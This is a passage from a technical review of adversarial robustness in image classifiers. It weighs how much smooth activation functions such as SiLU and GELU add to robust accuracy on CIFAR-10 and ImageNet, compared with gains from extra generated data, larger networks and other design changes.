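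Some of these differences are no larger than the variation between training runs. Gowal and colleagues trained the ReLU network ten times in each setting, and its robust accuracy varied by about ±0.23 points without extra data and ±0.25 with it. If those are standard deviations, a single run of an equally good activation would often differ from the ReLU average by 0.2 or 0.3 points. The differences for Leaky ReLU in both settings, and for GELU and softplus without extra data, are this small. SiLU's gains of 0.6 and 1.13 points are about two and a half times and more than four times the expected variation, so at least the larger gain is probably real. For each alternative to ReLU, Gowal and colleagues trained two networks and kept the one that did better on held-out images, but with so little variation between runs, this adds at most 0.13 points on average.

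The ResNet-18 figures are harder to judge because Amini and colleagues don't report run-to-run variation. They also chose each run's best epoch by its accuracy under PGD on the test images, which slightly inflates every figure in the column. If their runs varied as much as those of Gowal and colleagues, two single runs would typically differ by about 0.3 points. GELU's lead of 1.35 points over ReLU and ELU's deficit of 1.12 points would then be clearly larger than the variation between runs. SiLU's lead of 0.77 points would be less clear, and the two learned shapes would be indistinguishable from ReLU.

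Studies disagree about SiLU by more than chance variation of this size can explain. It beat ReLU on ResNet-18 here, but trailed it by 0.3, 1.1 and 3.3 points in the three earlier comparisons on the same network and dataset. Differences in training recipe must account for most of that range. In the CIFAR-10 comparisons, GELU has been more consistent, ranging from 0.1 points below ReLU to 1.4 above, and ELU has nearly always come last.

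Ordinary training settings can matter more than the choice of activation function. When Gowal and colleagues replaced their stepwise learning-rate schedule with a smooth cosine one, the ReLU network lost 3.3 points, and when they removed the penalty on large weights, it lost 5.1. They point out that the stepwise schedule had been tuned over years of work on adversarially trained WideResNets. Most of those networks used ReLU, so testing a new activation function without retuning these settings may understate how well it can perform.

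### Data, size and design

The next table compares these gains with others, in points of AutoAttack accuracy. The figures from Gowal and colleagues and Amini and colleagues come from the close substitutes described above. "WRN" stands for WideResNet and is followed by the network's depth and width multiplier.

| Change | Dataset and budget | Model | Study | Robust accuracy (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
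| SiLU for ReLU | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WRN-28-10 | Gowal and colleagues | 50.80 → 51.40 | 0.6 |
| SiLU for ReLU, with extra photographs | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WRN-28-10 | Gowal and colleagues | 58.41 → 59.54 | 1.1 |
| GELU for ReLU | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ResNet-18 | Amini and colleagues | 47.77 → 49.12 | 1.4 |
| GELU for ReLU | ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50 | Bai and colleagues | 26.41 → 35.51 | 9.1 |
| 500,000 extra photographs | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WRN-28-10, ReLU | Gowal and colleagues | 50.80 → 58.41 | 7.6 |
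| Five times as many weights | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WRN-28-10 → WRN-34-20, ReLU | Gowal and colleagues | 50.80 → 52.91 | 2.1 |
| 1 million generated images | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WRN-28-10, SiLU | Wang and colleagues | 54.37 → 63.35 | 9.0 |
| 50 million generated images instead of 1 million | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WRN-28-10, SiLU | Wang and colleagues | 63.35 → 64.53 | 1.2 |
| Larger network and more training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WRN-70-16 → WRN-94-16, SiLU | Bartoldson and colleagues | 70.69 → 73.71 | 3.0 |
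| Several design changes together | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WRN-70-16 | Peng and colleagues | 65.02 → 66.33 | 1.3 |
| Several design changes together | ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-101 | Peng and colleagues | 39.78 → 46.26 | 6.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the largest gains come from data. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) made new training images in the ten classes with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, trained only on CIFAR-10. Adding a million of these images gave a gain of 9 points. They kept the number of training steps fixed, so the gain came from the variety of the images, not longer training. It is 8 to 15 times the gain that Gowal and colleagues found for SiLU.

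The quality of the images mattered too. When Wang and colleagues generated a million images with 5 refinement steps instead of 20, the images were poorer and the network trained with them scored 57.78%, 5.6 points lower. They also trained one configuration five times, and the results varied by only ±0.12 points, so chance is unlikely to explain these differences.

The gain from changing the activation looks negligible beside that from the first million images, but a designer who already has those images can expect much less from adding more. Going from 1 million to 50 million images added only 1.2 points to the same network with the same amount of training, about as much as SiLU added for Gowal and colleagues when they had extra photographs. Using five times as many weights added 2.1 points without extra data and 2.5 with it, and SiLU added between a quarter and a half as much. Changing the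 activation takes far fewer resources than adding images or weights.

More images help further if the network is larger and trains for longer. Wang and colleagues reached 67.31% with WideResNet-28-10 by training for six times as many epochs on 20 million generated images, with larger batches. With WideResNet-70-16 and 50 million images, they reached 70.69%.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how best to divide computation between network size and data. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality. For images as good as real ones, one of their fitted formulas for the loss is

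L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The fit implied that the network and the dataset should grow at roughly the same rate, and that the WideResNet-70-16 of Wang and colleagues was too large for its training budget. A network with less than a third as many weights, trained on more images with the same total computation, reached 71.59%. The best network had 94 layers, trained on 500 million samples, and reached 73.71%.

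Changing other parts of the design along with the activation has also brought modest gains on CIFAR-10. *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) changed the balance between depth and width, the layers that first shrink the image, and the structure of each block, including a switch to a smooth activation function. Together these changes added 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 but 6.5 on ImageNet. The gains in the last two rows of the table therefore include any effect of the activation.

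### Do the gains add up?

Gowal and colleagues provide an unusually good check, because they measured several changes one at a time and then combined them. Starting from the WideResNet-28-10 with ReLU and no extra data, the separate gains were:

| Change | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-20 | 2.11 |
| Averaging the weights over the course of training | 1.30 |
| TRADES instead of ordinary adversarial training | 1.11 |
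| Batches of 512 images instead of 128 | 0.88 |
| SiLU instead of ReLU | 0.60 |
| Sum | 6.00 |

The network with all five changes reached 56.82%, a gain of 6.02 points. Such a close match must be partly luck, since each figure could be off by a few tenths. But the changes clearly didn't cancel one another out, as they would have if they had all been fixing the same fault. The check can't confirm SiLU's share of the gain, because Gowal and colleagues didn't report results for the combined network with ReLU.

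More data seems to increase the advantage of some smooth functions. Gowal and colleagues found that the extra photographs almost doubled SiLU's lead over ReLU and moved GELU from a tiny deficit to a lead of 0.96 points. Dai and colleagues had earlier seen PSSiLU's lead on ResNet-18 grow from 0.8 to 4.5 points with synthetic images, which they attributed to less overfitting. Softplus, however, fell further behind ReLU when data was added.

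Larger networks may reduce the advantage. PSSiLU's lead with synthetic data was 2.7 points on WideResNet-28-10, compared with 4.5 on the much smaller ResNet-18, and Singla and colleagues found that very wide ReLU networks performed as well as SiLU networks. In the formula from Bartoldson and colleagues, if a better activation mainly lowers A, it makes each weight more useful and its benefit fades as N grows, but if it lowers E, the benefit lasts at any size. Their fits can't separate the two cases because they used SiLU in every network. Fitting the same curve to ReLU networks would separate them, and small networks might be enough to see the trend.

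Their results also help show how much a single percentage point of robust accuracy matters. The fitted curves level off near 90%, and reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which they estimate would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. Part of the shortfall from 100% comes from invalid test images. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the best network had misclassified, and GPT-4 classified them as well. On this evidence, they judged 727 of the images invalid because the perturbation had erased the original object or made it look like another class. If people classify all the remaining test images correctly, average human accuracy on the attacked images would be 90.46%.

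Three colleagues are a small sample, and they examined only attacks on one network. But if the estimate is roughly right, the best network was about 17 points below human accuracy, a smaller gap than the 26 points to a perfect score. Scaling raised accuracy by 3 points, from 70.69% to 73.71%, and took a great deal of compute. An activation function that added even one point at this level would be worth having, though nobody has shown that one does.

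### What the leading networks use

Amini and colleagues reported in 2024 that they had reached first place on four RobustBench lists, each time by adding MeanSparse to a network someone else had trained. In Bunzel's 2026 count, their CIFAR-10 entry at 8/255 was still the best on the list.

| Dataset and budget | Underlying network | Activation | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
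| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 from Bartoldson and colleagues | SiLU | 75.28 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 128/255 | WideResNet-70-16 from Wang and colleagues | SiLU | 87.28 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 from Wang and colleagues | SiLU | 44.78 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L, a transformer | probably GELU, the usual choice in transformers | 62.12 |

An attack with BPDA later lowered the CIFAR-100 figure to 42.25%. The underlying networks already led the lists for both CIFAR datasets before anyone added MeanSparse.

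The networks in the table aren't independent evidence that smooth activations are better. Gowal and colleagues used SiLU in their record-setting network in 2020. Wang and colleagues, who built on a later group's training code, also used SiLU, and Bartoldson and colleagues followed Wang and colleagues. Each team was studying data or scale and had no reason to vary the activation. The leaderboard therefore shows that SiLU is good enough to set records, but not whether ReLU would have done nearly as well or whether a sharper Swish, which did best in the 2026 curvature study, would have done better.

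### ImageNet, transformers and other perturbations

The activation function makes a larger difference on ImageNet. Peng and colleagues tested design changes to a ResNet-50 one at a time, using a fast form of adversarial training and a ten-step PGD attack at 4/255. The unmodified network with ReLU had 30.59% robust accuracy.

| Single change to ResNet-50 | Gain in clean accuracy (points) | Gain under PGD (points) |
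|---|---|---|
| SiLU | 2.14 | 3.48 |
| Swish with a learned α (PSiLU) | 0.33 | 3.17 |
| GELU | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| Shrinking the image later in the network | 1.03 | 2.49 |
| Squeeze-and-excitation blocks, which rescale each channel | 1.78 | 2.05 |
| PSSiLU | 1.38 | 1.63 |
| 96 channels in the first layer instead of 64 | 1.24 | 1.47 |

Switching to SiLU raised both clean and robust accuracy more than any other change in this table, which suggests that the choice of activation is important. The attack was weaker than AutoAttack, but gradient masking is unlikely to explain the gain because SiLU is smooth.

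The size of the ImageNet effect is uncertain. GELU gained 2.5 points here and 9.1 in experiments by Bai and colleagues, although both groups used ResNet-50 and the same budget. Xie and colleagues had found a gain of 9.3 points for SiLU. The attacks differed, but a stronger attack wouldn't normally widen the gap so much, so the training recipe is the more likely cause. Even the smallest of these gains is well above those for SiLU and GELU on CIFAR-10.

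Activation functions with learned shapes transferred less well. One of them, PSSiLU, beat SiLU on CIFAR-10 in experiments by Dai and colleagues, but on ImageNet it gained less than half as much as SiLU. It also came half a point behind SiLU in the ResNet-18 comparison by Amini and colleagues, so even its CIFAR-10 advantage may have depended on the training recipe that Dai and colleagues used.

The evidence for transformers is only indirect. Bai and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 with GELU matched the robustness of a transformer of similar size, which suggests that GELU accounts for much of the robustness that people had credited to the transformer's design. A direct test would replace GELU with ReLU in an adversarially trained transformer, but it's unclear whether anyone has done this. The result might differ from that in a convolutional network, because the smooth nonlinear steps in the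 transformer's attention layers would remain after the swap.

The same gap exists for other kinds of perturbation. RobustBench also ranks networks by their accuracy under perturbations of limited Euclidean length and under common corruptions such as noise and blur. Gowal and colleagues' recipe, which includes SiLU, raised the best CIFAR-10 result without extra data from 69.24% to 74.50% at a Euclidean budget of 128/255, and Wang and colleagues later reached 84.86% with generated images. Both recipes therefore also work against Euclidean attacks, but because both groups used SiLU throughout those experiments, the results don't isolate the activation's contribution.
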